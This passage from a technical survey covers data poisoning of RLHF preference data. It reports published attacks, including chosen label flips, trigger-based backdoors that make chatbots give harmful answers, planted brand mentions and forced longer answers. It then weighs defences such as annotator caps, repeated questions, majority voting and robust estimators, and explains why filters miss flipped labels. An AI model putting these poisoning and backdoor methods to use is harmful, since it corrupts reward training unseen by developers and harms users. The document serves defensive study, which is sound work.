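The shopping test used 4,500 comparisons between Amazon product reviews. With a small neural network reading fixed text embeddings, flipping 45 labels (1%) gave 60–70% success and flipping 225 (5%) gave complete success. With a linear model on the same embeddings, which is nearly the same as a linear reward head, complete success took 450 flips (10%).

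I would not count on that advantage in a small dataset.

The linear model matched the labels on 92.3% of its training pairs and the neural network matched them on all of its pairs, so the network could fit false labels that the linear model could not. With only 100 pairs, a lightly regularised linear head can usually fit false labels too.

The linear model picked the preferred review in 91.5% of test pairs, which implies a signal strength of about 1.4 along its own reward direction. The centroid calculation implies that reversing the model's preference along that direction would require corrupting about 26% of the labels. The attack needed no more than 10%, probably because it only had to change the score of one review, and comparisons with one review lie mostly along other directions.

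Each of the three robots had 1,250 pairs. Flipping 10% of the labels (125) to promote a target gave a success rate of about 90% for Hopper, a one-legged robot, but just over 50% for Reacher and Walker. In the Atari games, where the reward model learns from images, flipping 5% gave a success rate of nearly 50%. Demotion was often easier, and for Hopper it almost always succeeded with 1% of the labels flipped. That is 12 or 13 labels, which one annotator could easily supply.

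On the robot tasks, it made almost no difference whether the attacker knew the network's design, and success fell only slowly as the attacker saw less of the data. A simple rule that picks pairs by their similarity to the target often did as well as much slower methods that estimate how flipping each label would affect training. The attacks hardly changed accuracy on ordinary test pairs, and none of the defences Wu and colleagues tried was consistently effective.

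### Longer answers and favoured brands

Changing a general habit seems to take many more flips than promoting one answer. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to make a chatbot write longer answers, which take more computation to generate. Their attack, RankPoison, flipped about 16,500 labels, or 5% of a 330,000-pair version of the safety dataset. The chatbot, again based on LLaMA-7B, had its average answer grow from 63 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 86, an increase of 36%. It gave a longer answer than the chatbot trained on the unaltered labels for 73% of prompts.

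Flipping the same number of labels at random gave longer answers for 57% of prompts. Wang and colleagues drew these random flips only from pairs in which the annotator had preferred the shorter answer, so every flip favoured length. A careless annotator would make errors in both directions, and many of the errors would cancel out, so this experiment doesn't test the effect of carelessness.

The reward model changed less than the chatbot. It scored the longer answer higher in 41.5% of test pairs before the attack and 50.2% afterwards, so 16,500 flips removed a mild preference for short answers without creating one for long answers. The centroid calculation gives a similar result. If the training labels favoured short answers as often as the honest reward model did, the signal strength would be about 0.21, and cancelling it would take 4.6% of the labels. The agreement may be partly luck, since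 the reward model was a fully trained network and the attack didn't pick flips by their contributions.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added new preference pairs instead of flipping labels. They wanted to make a chatbot mention a particular name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, positively or negatively. They added 2,000 pairs to 44,000 from HH-RLHF, and 3,500 to 349,000 from Stanford Human Preferences. The reward model then preferred an answer with the planted mention to a good ordinary one in 88% of HH-RLHF comparisons, up from 22%, and in 90% of Stanford comparisons, up from 65%. Its accuracy on pairs like the original ones stayed at about 72%.

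They then trained a language model by having it write 32 answers to each prompt and learn from the one that the reward model scored highest. After three rounds, they counted 18 of 24 attacks as successful, meaning that at least 10% of the chosen answers mentioned the name with the intended sentiment and the share was rising. Ten of the 12 positive attacks reached 95% or more. Negative attacks were much harder, and five of the 12 ended at 3% or less.

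The Stanford dataset is eight times the size of the other, but fewer than twice as many added pairs produced a similar preference in the reward model. This suggests that the number of added pairs doesn't always have to grow in proportion to the dataset, as it does in the theoretical upper bound. However, the Stanford attack started with an advantage, because a reward model trained without the added pairs already gave high scores to the planted answers, which a capable language model had written.

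Best-of-Venom gives little indication of what an ordinary annotator could do, because the attackers wrote the answers themselves and also corrupted the examples used to train the chatbot before the reward model was applied. Flipping labels can't directly teach a reward model to favour a brand that no answer in the dataset mentions.

### Triggers and the 0.5% figure

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) attacked direct preference optimisation on a dataset of 42,537 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. In each corrupted pair, they flipped the label and added a trigger to the prompt, so that the language model would give harmful answers whenever the trigger appeared. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

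With 0.5% of the pairs corrupted (about 212), Llama 2 7B reached a rating of 3.4 when the attacker chose the pairs by their effect on training, and 2.3 when the attacker chose them at random. An attacker choosing at random had to corrupt 4%, or about 1,700 pairs, to bring the model to 3.4. At 0.1%, or about 43 pairs, the selection method made no difference.

Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast their 0.5% with the 4% or more that Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr needed in an earlier attack on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a language model on a reward model's scores. The comparison is a bit misleading, because direct preference optimisation also took about 4% when the attacker picked pairs at random. Most of the reduction came from choosing the pairs well. The training method may still matter, because Rando and Tramèr also tried choosing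 pairs, by the gap in reward between the two answers, and it didn't help.

The attack was far harder without a trigger. On Mistral 7B, even well-chosen flips without a trigger had less effect than random flips with one. One likely reason is that no honest pair contains the trigger, so nothing in the data contradicts the false labels, while false labels without a trigger have to outweigh the honest ones. Choosing which labels to flip still helped without a trigger, as flipping a well-chosen 25% (about 10,600) had the same effect as flipping 50% at random.

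Annotators usually can't edit prompts, but they may be able to plant a trigger without doing so. Wang and colleagues used questions beginning with "How" as the trigger because the dataset already had many of them. After the attack, the chatbot gave longer answers than before to 70% of these questions and to 54% of other prompts.

The most damaging pairs also depended on the language model. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top 0.5%, and Llama 2 7B had almost none in common with either. An attacker who guessed the wrong model would lose much of the benefit of choosing which pairs to corrupt. This differs from the robot results, perhaps because similarity to a single target depends less on the model than a pair's general effect on harmfulness does.

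### Newer tests on large datasets

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of chosen and random flips. They trained reward models based on Llama 3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 safety pairs. They then used internal features that distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones to find and flip the labels that most strongly supported safety.

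Flipping 0.5% of the labels in this way, or about 510, cut the smaller model's accuracy on safety comparisons from 92.3% to 83.1%, and the larger model's from 94.9% to 86.9%. With 5% flipped, accuracy fell to 71.8% and 75.1%. Flipping 5% at random left accuracy at 92.8% and 93.9%. Accuracy on ordinary chat stayed around 90% under the deliberately chosen flips, so a developer who tested only chat would have missed the drop in safety accuracy.

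The first 510 flipped labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by nine percentage points, and the next 4,600 lowered it by another eleven. Diminishing returns like these would be expected if a small share of the labels had most of the influence. Even with 5% of the labels flipped, both models still performed well above chance.

Shi and colleagues tested a selection rule based on Pathmanathan and colleagues' work on reward models, without using triggers. Flipping 0.5% of labels lowered safety accuracy by only about two points. Flipping 5% lowered it by about 14 points, but chat accuracy also fell to between 54% and 58%, a drop that would be easy to notice. Selected flips still lowered accuracy more than random ones, but the earlier result at 0.5% did not carry over to this setting.

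In 2025, Kusaka and colleagues started from a 5% attack that also lengthened answers, with a different model and dataset. A 2026 paper on robust training by Yang and colleagues cites several more poisoning experiments from 2025.

None of the experiments described above used a language model with more than 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the results apply to the largest models. Shi and colleagues' larger model was three times the size of the smaller one and lost about one point less, so the extra size gave little protection.

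### Tests with a few hundred labels or fewer

Two of the data-efficient methods come with claims about noisy labels. The abstract of the 2026 version of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* reports that the method is robust to "noisy exemplars", but it doesn't give an error rate or specify whether the errors were random or chosen. The ablations in the 2025 preprint vary the number of examples, not the number that are wrong. The claim is hard to use without knowing how many errors there were and how they were selected, because a model can withstand most random errors and still be moved by a single chosen one.

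Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA, a method that rewards simulated robots for resembling a preferred set, using 100 to 500 labelled pairs per task. They flipped 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random. Averaged over the six main tasks, SARA's robots scored 78 with the original labels, 78 with 20% flipped and 71 with 40% flipped. Robots rewarded by a standard Bradley–Terry model scored 77, 67 and 61 respectively.

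SARA's rewards were less robust than the robots' scores suggest. The average correlation between SARA's rewards and the simulator's true rewards fell from 0.49 to 0.37 with 20% of labels flipped, and to 0.20 with 40%. At 20%, the robots evidently learned to move just as well from a worse reward. Results for single tasks are also noisy. On one task, another method scored higher with 40% of labels flipped (55) than with 20% (29).

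In the smallest test with deliberate flips so far, Yang and colleagues searched for seven flipped labels planted among 50 preference pairs. The flips weren't meant to cause any particular harm.

### The experiments side by side

Flips are "chosen" if the attacker selected them for their effect, and "random" otherwise. Counts are rounded.

| Experiment | Model | Pairs | Labels altered | Goal | Result |
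|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, safety | LLaMA-7B | 30,000 | 90 chosen flips (0.3%) | Promote or demote one answer | Complete success |
| Same, reviews | Small neural network | 4,500 | 225 chosen flips (5%) | Promote or demote one review | Complete success |
| Same, reviews | Linear model | 4,500 | 450 chosen flips (10%) | Promote or demote one review | Complete success |
| Same, Hopper | Small neural network | 1,250 | 125 chosen flips (10%) | Promote one movement | About 90% success |
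| Same, Hopper | Small neural network | 1,250 | 12 or 13 chosen flips (1%) | Demote one movement | Nearly complete success |
| Same, Reacher and Walker | Small neural network | 1,250 each | 125 chosen flips (10%) | Promote one movement | Just over 50% success |
| Same, Atari | Image network | – | Chosen flips (5%) | Promote one stretch of play | Nearly 50% success |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 330,000 | 16,500 chosen flips (5%) | Longer answers | 36% longer |
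| Baumgärtner and colleagues, HH-RLHF | FLAN-T5, 3B and 11B | 44,000 | 2,000 added pairs (4.6%) | Mention a name | All 6 positive attacks reached 95% |
| Same, Stanford | FLAN-T5, 3B and 11B | 349,000 | 3,500 added pairs (1%) | Mention a name | 4 of 6 positive attacks reached 95% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 42,537 | 212 chosen flips with triggers (0.5%) | Harmful answers | Harm rating of 3.4 out of 5 |
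| Same | Llama 2 7B | 42,537 | 1,700 random flips with triggers (4%) | Harmful answers | Harm rating of 3.4 out of 5 |
| Same, no trigger | Mistral 7B | 42,537 | 10,600 chosen flips (25%) | Harmful answers | Same effect as 50% at random |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Phi-3.5-mini | 160,000 | 8,000 chosen flips (5%) | Longer answers | 55% longer |
| Shi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | 102,000 | 510 chosen flips (0.5%) | Lower safety accuracy | Down 9 and 8 points |
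| Same | Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | 102,000 | 5,100 chosen flips (5%) | Lower safety accuracy | Down 21 and 20 points |
| Same | Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | 102,000 | 5,100 random flips (5%) | None | Changed by less than 1 point |
| Yang and colleagues | Log-linear policy on DistilBERT | 50 | 7 planted flips (14%) | Reproduce a planted change | Found all 7 |
| Rajaram and colleagues | SARA | 100–500 | 20–100 random flips (20%) | None | Average score unchanged |
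| Same | SARA | 100–500 | 40–200 random flips (40%) | None | Average score down 9% |
| *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* | Activation reward model | – | "Noisy exemplars", rate not given in the abstract | – | Described as robust |

### What to expect with a hundred labels

None of these experiments measured how few chosen label flips it takes to damage a few-shot reward model. The tests that measured damage from chosen flips used at least 1,250 pairs, and SARA's tests on 100 to 500 pairs used only random errors. The argument that a handful of labels is enough to damage a model trained on a small dataset is based on calculation.

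The table shows the typical number of chosen flips needed to reverse one verdict of a centroid model, again assuming normally distributed contributions. The smallest and third sizes match the smallest and largest example sets in the Activation Reward Models preprint, although that method isn't a centroid model.

| Labels | Signal strength 0.2 | Signal strength 0.5 | Signal strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
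| 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 130 | 6 | 15 | 28 |
| 500 | 22 | about 57 | about 106 |

These numbers correspond to percentages from 4% to 21%, mostly higher than those in the large experiments. A single annotator may have supplied every label in a small dataset, so the higher percentages don't make small datasets safer.

The calculation also predicts the effect of random errors. With a signal strength of 0.2 and 500 labels, the verdict has a 0.4% chance of being wrong after 20% of the labels are flipped at random, and a 19% chance after 40% are flipped. With 100 labels, the chance rises from 2% with no flips to 12% and 35%. SARA's results roughly match this pattern, as its robots coped with 20% and did worse with 40%. This is only weak support, since SARA isn't a centroid model and most reasonable methods would show the same pattern.

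Two findings from the large experiments probably apply to small datasets. Flipping labels selected by the attacker did more damage than flipping random ones in nearly every direct comparison, and the centroid calculation suggests this holds at any dataset size. Targeted attacks also tended to leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, and they would be even harder to notice with few held-out pairs.

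The effect of corrupted labels is less clear for methods that use labels to choose parts of a network. The PreferenceHack results showed that 80 honest examples can change an activation reward model's verdicts a lot, but it is unknown how much of that change depends on any five of them.

A developer could test this with little compute by copying a dataset of 80 or 100 trusted labels, flipping the few that contribute most to a chosen verdict, and refitting the model. They could then compare the result with refits on equally many random flips. For a centroid model, they can calculate whether the chosen verdict reverses without refitting, so the useful result would be how many other verdicts change with it. For an activation reward model, the test would also show whether a few false labels can change which attention heads the method selects.

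## Counting annotators instead of labels

In a set of 100 labels with a signal strength of 0.2, about five well-chosen flips reverse a verdict. If ten people supplied ten labels each, any of them could do that alone, but only if their queue contained all five of the most influential pairs. If the developer assigns pairs at random, the chance that one of the ten gets all five is about one in 30,000.

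### Two malicious annotators out of ten

An annotator who can't choose which pairs to label does best by always picking the answer that helps their side. They don't need to know anything about the other pairs or labels, but they have to guess from the text which answer that is.

In the running example, the honest labels favour the winning answer by a total of about 20, and 58% of them support it. A malicious annotator reverses only the labels in their queue that support it, which lowers the total by about 1.01 per label in the queue, or 10.1 for a queue of ten. One malicious annotator therefore halves the total, and two bring it to just below zero. Because datasets vary, the chance of a wrong verdict is 2% with no malicious annotators, 15% with one, 51% with two and 88% with three. Two malicious annotators change about 12 labels between them, more than twice as many as an attacker who could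 flip any label would need to change.

An annotator who answers at random does much less damage. Their ten labels add nothing on average, so the expected total falls from 20 to 18. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models careless annotators as people who label properly some of the time and otherwise pick at random. An annotator who gives the opposite of their honest opinion on every pair lowers the total by only 4, because many of the reversed labels support the verdict.

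The share of annotators needed to bring the expected total to zero depends on signal strength but not on the size of the dataset.

| Signal strength | Share of labels, if the attacker can flip any of them | Share of annotators, if pairs are assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.3% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 11.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 21.1% | 46% |

For a real centroid model, a developer can compute exactly how few annotators could reverse a verdict. By the same argument as for single labels, they add up the positive contributions in each annotator's queue, sort the annotators from largest sum to smallest, and count down the list until the running total exceeds half the verdict's total. In roughly a third of datasets like the running example, one annotator could reverse the verdict alone, because several influential pairs happened to be in their queue.

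### How often annotators agree

These calculations treat everyone else as honest, but honest annotators disagree a lot. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) puts annotator consistency at Anthropic and NVIDIA at 60–70%. The original papers give a wider range and don't all measure the same thing.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports the figure of about 63% for HH-RLHF, which is the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, not between two crowdworkers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), people comparing summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), agreement was 72.6% among the people who labelled the training data and 77.3% in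 a separate group who hadn't taken the screening test.

Agreement also depends on the question. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), whose annotators followed a detailed rubric, reports around 80%.

If every pair had one right answer and annotators made mistakes independently, 72% agreement would mean that each annotator was wrong about 17% of the time, since 0.83² + 0.17² is 0.72. Agreement of 63% would mean an error rate of about 25%. The true error rates could be lower, because differences in taste reduce agreement without anyone being wrong, or higher, because two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

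### Differences of taste, ties and slips

Taste seems to explain a large part of the disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several labels per pair and found that annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. The researchers read samples of such pairs and linked over 75% of the disagreements to factors such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. Errors in the answers, such as invented facts, played a part in 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

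Some disagreements between annotators are really ties. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained annotators and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs of answers and could call a pair equal. The two groups gave the same judgement on 70% of pairs and preferred opposite answers on only 4.5%. On most of the rest, one group must have seen a tie. If annotators had to choose, many of these ties would become nearly random labels.

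A developer can separate slips from differences in taste by asking the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, or 58.6% when their original preference had been slight. The overall figure is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it is about as low as the agreement between different people, so not all disagreement can come from settled tastes.

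Ghafouri and colleagues found a more extreme case in PRISM, where one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. They called a PluriHarms annotator inconsistent if their ratings within a theme varied a lot compared with random selections of their own ratings. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as less harmful than the more consistent half did, and the 13.2-point shift mentioned earlier is the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

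They then took majority votes of five annotators. Using only the more consistent half changed the majority on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. So the choice of annotators matters, but it's less clear that the consistent ones are right, because someone who distinguishes between mild and serious prompts on the same theme might get a lower consistency score.

An honest minority opinion and a mistake affect the flip count in the same way, since both lower the signal strength. But they call for different responses, because a developer who removes every dissenting label as an error will get a model that looks harder to attack but doesn't reflect the food historian's opinion.

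### When everyone makes the same mistake

Shared errors don't cancel out the way random ones do. Suppose all ten annotators are honest, but each gets tired on a fifth of their pairs and picks the longer answer. If the verdict is that a short answer beats a long one, and a label's effect on that verdict depends on which answer is longer, these errors do as much damage as two malicious annotators. The total falls from 20 to about zero, whereas random picks on the same pairs would have lowered it only to 16.

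There is some evidence that annotators share habits of this kind. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators preferred the higher-quality output in 66.9% of comparisons, and about two thirds of that advantage over chance was associated with length. The better outputs also tended to be longer, so some annotators may have been recognising quality. Not everyone likes long answers, since length was the most common source of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*.

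Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that researchers shouldn't assume errors are independent of what people are labelling. Their model lets the chance of a flip depend on the length of the answers, how hard the text is to predict, and how close the two answers are in reward. Most robustness experiments make the simpler assumption that errors are random. When Zhang, Jing and colleagues flipped 20% of labels at random, accuracy on HH-RLHF fell only from 68.1% to 66.5%, but on another dataset it fell from 83.9% to 69.4%. A 20% error rate is what you would get if 40% of annotators answered at random.

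Working conditions could also produce shared errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under strain may start to favour emotionally validating answers. If a fraction f of labels come from people in that state, and the state changes their chance of preferring an answer by δ, the average preference shifts by fδ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%, however many labels the developer collects. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis, but most of the evidence about strain comes from content moderation, and nobody has yet measured the effect in preference labels.

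Similar labels also carry less information than independent ones. If people work in groups of n and their answers have a correlation of ρ within each group, the number of labels has to be divided by

1 + (n − 1)ρ.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are worth about 48 independent ones. The same formula applies when each person gives ten labels. With the same correlation, the 100 labels in the running example are worth about 53 independent ones, and the chance of a wrong verdict without any attack rises from 2% to 7%.

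The way developers collect pairs can make this worse. Ouyang and colleagues asked people to rank four to nine answers to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. They found these pairs so strongly correlated that shuffling them into one dataset caused overfitting. In a set of 100 pairs, one person's ranking of nine answers would supply 36.

### Three labels per pair or three times as many pairs?

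A developer who can pay for 300 labels could collect one label on each of 300 pairs, or three labels on each of 100 pairs and use the majority label for each.

Against an attacker who can change any label, 300 pairs are better than 100. With 300 pairs, reversing the verdict takes about 13 flips, or 4.3% of the labels. With 100 pairs, the attacker has to change about five majorities. Each takes two flips if the honest annotators all agreed, so the attack takes at most about ten flips.

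When the honest labels split two to one, a single flip changes the majority. At 72% agreement, about 42% of pairs would split this way. The majority vote also corrects some honest errors, which strengthens the signal, but the net result is still only about eight flips, assuming splits are as common among influential pairs as among the rest.

The attacker benefits because a majority vote discards the outvoted honest label. If the model averages the three labels instead, and the honest annotators agree, the count goes back up to 13.

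Repetition works better when the attackers are annotators who can't choose which pairs they label. The table gives the chance of a wrong verdict when ten people supply 30 labels each, pairs are assigned at random, and a single label has a signal strength of 0.2.

| Malicious annotators | 300 pairs, one label each | 100 pairs, majority of three, honest annotators always agree | 100 pairs, majority of three, honest annotators agree 72% of the time |
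|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 52% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 98% | 44% | 81% |

With no malicious annotators, labeling more pairs is better than repeating labels. With two, taking a majority vote on repeated labels helps a lot, because random assignment puts both of them on only about seven of the 100 pairs. When only one is assigned to a pair, that annotator can change the vote only if the honest annotators disagree with each other. Disagreement among honest annotators therefore removes much of the benefit, and clearer instructions would make repetition more useful. Averaging the labels instead of taking a vote removes the benefit altogether, so two malicious annotators would again have about an even chance of reversing the verdict.

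The protection also depends on annotators not knowing who else has labelled a pair. If two malicious annotators could arrange to share all 30 of their pairs, they would control 30 majorities instead of seven. If honest annotators always agree, that would take the total from 20 to about −10.

Honest discussion between annotators can also make their labels less independent. Stiennon and colleagues gave their annotators a shared chat room to discuss difficult comparisons. The researchers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons overall, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion may well have corrected mistakes, but three labels from people who have just persuaded each other provide little more evidence than one.

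Stiennon and colleagues also tested repeated labeling with honest annotators. A majority vote of three agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single label. If all the disagreement had come from random choices between equally good options, the majority vote wouldn't have helped. If annotators and researchers had each independently made errors 17% of the time, agreement would have risen to about 78%. Most pairs therefore seem to have one option that most people prefer, although this doesn't show whether the minority were mistaken or had different tastes. The researchers still usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs.

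Collecting three labels per pair can also expose a dishonest annotator, because each person's 30 labels can be compared with 60 from other people. An honest annotator would match about 43 of those 60, while one who always picked the answer that helped their side would match about 25. An attacker who lied on only a few pairs would be much harder to detect.

### Caps, identity checks and repeated questions

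In the running example, someone who supplies 20 of the 100 labels has about an even chance of reversing the verdict alone. If each person were capped at five labels, four people would have to work together to have the same chance.

Without a cap on labels per annotator, a few people often supply most of the labels. About 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of Bai and colleagues' data, an average of 4% each. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a much larger preference dataset, but used fewer than 20 trained annotators for its human labels. Neither project tested a cap, so the case for one rests on the arithmetic.

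A developer can also check afterwards whether one person had too much influence. *JudgmentBench* removed each annotator in turn, and the 66.9% figure stayed between 66.1% and 67.5%. This suggests that no single annotator had much influence on the result, but it doesn't rule out the influence of two annotators working together.

Caps only work if each account belongs to a different person. Someone with two of the ten accounts in the running example has 20% of the labels, whatever the cap on each account. Developers could check identity documents or payment details, but there is little evidence about how well this works for preference data. The published checks mostly test ability. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers before they could start, and a separate team then reviewed their work in batches. Someone guessing on such a test with 20 questions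 would pass about once in 5,000 attempts, but a competent annotator who planned to submit false labels later would pass by answering the test honestly.

Bai and colleagues used a lighter check. They read samples of what crowdworkers wrote in their conversations and banned a few whose work was very poor, but didn't filter anyone by agreement.

Inconsistent answers to repeated questions are better evidence of carelessness. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), which collected ratings of how attractive images are, excluded 16 of 145 annotators for answering repeated items inconsistently or giving nearly the same answer to everything. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked phrases in research papers as annoying or not. On 80 hidden repeats, one gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. One of them also used the "annoying" label more often in a batch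 labelled on a different day. A developer who collects a small dataset in one afternoon would miss this drift.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that this adds about 5% to the cost of a large project. But they say that a reliable estimate of a person's consistency needs 15–20 repeats, which is more than the ten labels each annotator supplies in the running example. For a few-shot dataset, it would be more practical to recruit people who have already shown they are consistent on a larger project.

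In *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023) compared 751 annotators' work on 42,611 search-rating tasks with experts' answers. They found that an annotator's recent error rate was among the best predictors of new errors. By contrast, Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other personal traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent.

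However, removing careless annotators may not be worthwhile. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out people with low agreement didn't improve their reward model. This fits the calculation that someone answering at random wastes only their own share of the labels, and people with low agreement usually do better than random.

Repeating questions won't catch an annotator who lies consistently. Someone who always chooses the longer answer will choose it again. Questions with known answers can catch a consistent liar, but only if they cover the subject of the lie. For example, twenty questions about boiling eggs wouldn't expose an annotator who lies only when one of the answers recommends a particular brand of saucepan.

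## Replacing the average with a robust estimator

Screening and repeated questions will miss some dishonest annotators, so a developer may also want to combine labels so that a few bad ones have less influence. In the running example, with 100 labels and a signal strength of 0.2, five well-chosen flips reverse a centroid model's verdict. Statisticians have many replacements for the average, but they designed most of them to resist very large false values rather than flipped labels.

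### The median of the contributions

The simplest replacement is the median contribution. The model then scores higher whichever answer more than half of the labels favour, regardless of the size of their contributions. About 58 of the 100 contributions favour the winning answer, so eight flips produce a 50–50 split and a ninth reverses the result. The median therefore raises the flip count from 5 to about 8.

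Using the median instead of the average loses some accuracy when all the labels are honest. With 100 labels, the average gives the wrong result 2.3% of the time and the median 5.4%. If contributions are normally distributed, the median needs about 57% more labels to match the average's precision.

A less obvious drawback is that the median doesn't give each answer a score. Suppose a model has three difference vectors. From best to worst, the first ranks three answers A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three vectors favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. The median's ranking is therefore circular, so there is no best answer for training to move a language model towards.

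### A ceiling for every rule

No rule that uses only the labels can do much better than 8. Suppose 100 equally informative labels bear on whether A is better than B, and each agrees with the truth at a rate of q = 58%. (This q describes the data, unlike the qᵢ of a trained head.) About 58 labels then favour whichever of A and B is better, and an attacker who flips eight of them leaves a 50–50 split. Because the split is the same whether A or B is better, the rule must treat the two cases alike and gets one of them wrong.

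In general, no rule can withstand an attacker who flips a share q − ½ of the labels. This also holds when large contributions are more reliable than small ones, because the attacker can balance the labels of each size separately and still flip a total share of q − ½.

| Signal strength | Share to flip, average | Share to flip, median (the ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.3% | 7.9% |
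| 0.5 | 11.4% | 19.1% |
| 1 | 21.1% | 34.1% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 47.7% |

Here the median roughly doubles the flip count, and no robust estimator can do better. For Kirin's probe, which agreed with 61.5% of held-out labels, the share of labels that must be flipped would rise from 6.5% to at most 11.5%. Raising it further requires information that the labels don't contain, such as who supplied each one or which ones trusted staff have checked.

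### Medians of whole vectors

A developer who needs a score for every answer can take the median of each number separately across the difference vectors. This gives an ordinary weight vector but loses the extra protection, because a verdict adds up thousands of these medians and the sum behaves like an average again. The median also uses only the sign of each number, which weakens the signal. If the test comparison draws on many numbers at once, the flip count in the running example falls to about 4, one fewer than for the plain average.

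The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the difference vectors. Each vector pulls on the median with the same force, no matter how far away the vector is, so the median's breakdown point is one half. The median equals a weighted average of the vectors, in which each vector's weight is 1 divided by its distance from the median.

In an embedding with many dimensions, the difference vectors all lie at nearly the same distance from their average. If 100 difference vectors of length 1 are scattered evenly through 4,096 dimensions, their average has a length of only about 0.1, and each vector lies about 0.995 from it. The distances typically vary by about 0.2%, so the weights in the geometric median vary by about as much, and the geometric median almost coincides with the average. A flipped vector is part of the average like any other, so it also lies about 0.995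 away.

The geometric median is almost as accurate as the average but barely more robust to flipped labels. It helps more when the vectors differ in length, because it stops a few very long ones from dominating the estimate.

### Trimming and grouping

A trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest contributions and averages the rest. Dropping 10% from each end of the running example raises the flip count from 5 to 7, and dropping 25% raises it to 8. The attacker still does best by flipping the largest contributions first, so sorting gives the exact count. A trimmed mean can also prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because it may drop different labels for different comparisons.

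Median-of-means splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. Lecué and Lerasle prove that it keeps its usual accuracy despite a limited number of outliers of any size. For an estimate of d numbers with noise variance σ², the limit is on the order of σ²d outliers.

Grouping makes the result easier to change when an attacker can choose which labels to flip. With ten groups of ten labels, about seven group averages favour the winning answer, and the attacker has to reverse about three of them. The groups in the middle have totals of about 2, and flipping the largest contribution in a group usually lowers its total by more than 3. One flip per group is therefore normally enough, so the number of flips needed drops to about 3.

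| Rule, with 100 labels | Flips needed if well chosen | Wrong verdicts without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 2.3% |
| Geometric median | 5 | about 2.3% |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 7 | 2.6% |
| Trimmed mean, 25% from each end | 8 | 3.4% |
| Median | about 8 | 5.4% |
| Median of ten group averages | about 3 | about 4.5% |

The light trim looks like the best choice for a single important comparison, since it takes two more flipped labels to move than the plain average and loses almost no accuracy. But a developer could gain more by collecting better labels. Raising the signal strength from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the number of flips needed to move the plain average from 5 to 12.

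### Why filters miss a flipped label

Instead of changing the average, a developer could try to remove suspicious pairs first. Many filters flag vectors that are unusually long or far from the rest, but a flipped vector is neither. Spectral filters search for a direction in which the data vary too much, using products of each vector with itself, which stay the same when the vector changes sign. Subtracting the average first makes only a small difference when the average is short.

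Wu and colleagues tested four existing defences against their attacks. The first was a spectral filter, which they applied to the two answers' representations joined with the winner first, so that flipping a label changed the order. The second, Meta-Sift, also tries to identify corrupted data. The third trains a reward model, discards the pairs it fits worst and trains again. The fourth, ALIBI, adds noise to the labels during training to hide any single label's effect, then corrects for the noise statistically.

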